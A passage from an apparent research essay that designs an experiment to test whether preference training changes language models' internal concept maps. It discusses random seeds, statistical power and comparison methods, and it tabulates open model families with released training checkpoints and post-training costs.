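| Only instructions help | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Any sensible preferences help | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Only human preferences help | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

A study needs human preferences to distinguish the first row from the third, and AI preferences to distinguish the second from the third. The researchers would also have to report how far each copy moved from its starting point, because a copy that moved further might change more regardless of whose preferences it was trained on.

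Researchers would need to repeat each kind of training with several random seeds, which determine things like the order of the data. Ettinger and colleagues ran part of Olmo 3 32B's training twice with different seeds, and the two runs' scores differed by about 3 points on one mathematics test. If resemblance scores varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.02, five runs of each kind would give a standard error of about 0.013 for the difference between the two averages, so an effect of 0.05 would be clear. An effect of 0.01, like the gains from DPO in the OLMo 2 models, would need about 32 runs of each kind to reach twice its standard error. Repeating the experiment at several model sizes would show whether the effects disappear in small models.

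For each copy, the researchers would make one concept map from internal vectors and others from feature lists, triplets and ratings. They should show every copy the words in the same sentences and choose the layer using concepts outside the test. For the tasks, they could give all the copies the same worked examples and compare the probabilities of the possible answers, so that the plain-text copy isn't at a disadvantage. They should also calculate resemblance within categories, since sharper categories alone can raise the overall score.

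If training on human preferences changed the maps from all the tasks and the map from vectors, that would be good evidence that it had reorganised the model's concepts. A change in the answers alone would suggest that the model had only learned to use its concepts differently.

Several families of open models already provide much of what the experiment needs:

| Models | Sizes | Released stages | Main limitation |
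|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 1B, 7B, 13B, 32B | Base, SFT, DPO, final | AI preferences |
| Olmo 3 and 3.1 | 7B, 32B | Three pretraining stages, SFT, DPO, final | AI preferences; instructions in the final base model |
| Tülu 3 | 8B | SFT, DPO, final | AI preferences; undisclosed pretraining data |
| InternLM2 | 1.8B, 7B, 20B | Base, SFT, RLHF | No matching version trained on AI preferences |

The first three rows come from the list of checkpoints in *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) and from the developers' own reports. OLMo 2 is the most convenient for comparing sizes, and its developers also released the full training data and thousands of intermediate checkpoints, according to *2 OLMo 2 Furious*. Olmo 3 lets researchers go back to a point before its developers deliberately added instructions. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) used 21 checkpoints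 from Olmo 3's first pretraining stage alone. AMD has since released every stage of a newer model, according to the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026).

InternLM2 offers a quicker but less conclusive test, because its developers released versions from before and after RLHF. *Coopshift* (2026), a study of cooperation between models, includes it among seven series with a base, an instruction-tuned and a preference-trained or reinforcement-trained version. It also warns that, as with the GPT-3 family, it is easy to compare the wrong models. The instruction-tuned model came from InternLM2-Base, so the right comparison is with that model rather than InternLM2-7B, which had extra pretraining.

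A large laboratory could afford the computing, and many universities could afford it for smaller models. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of training Olmo 3 Think 32B at $2.75 million over 56 days. Post-training took about nine of those days, or roughly $440,000 at the same rate, including repeated trials to find good settings. A 7B model would cost much less. The base models are free, so the main thing missing is a large set of human verdicts on the same pairs of answers that an AI has judged.
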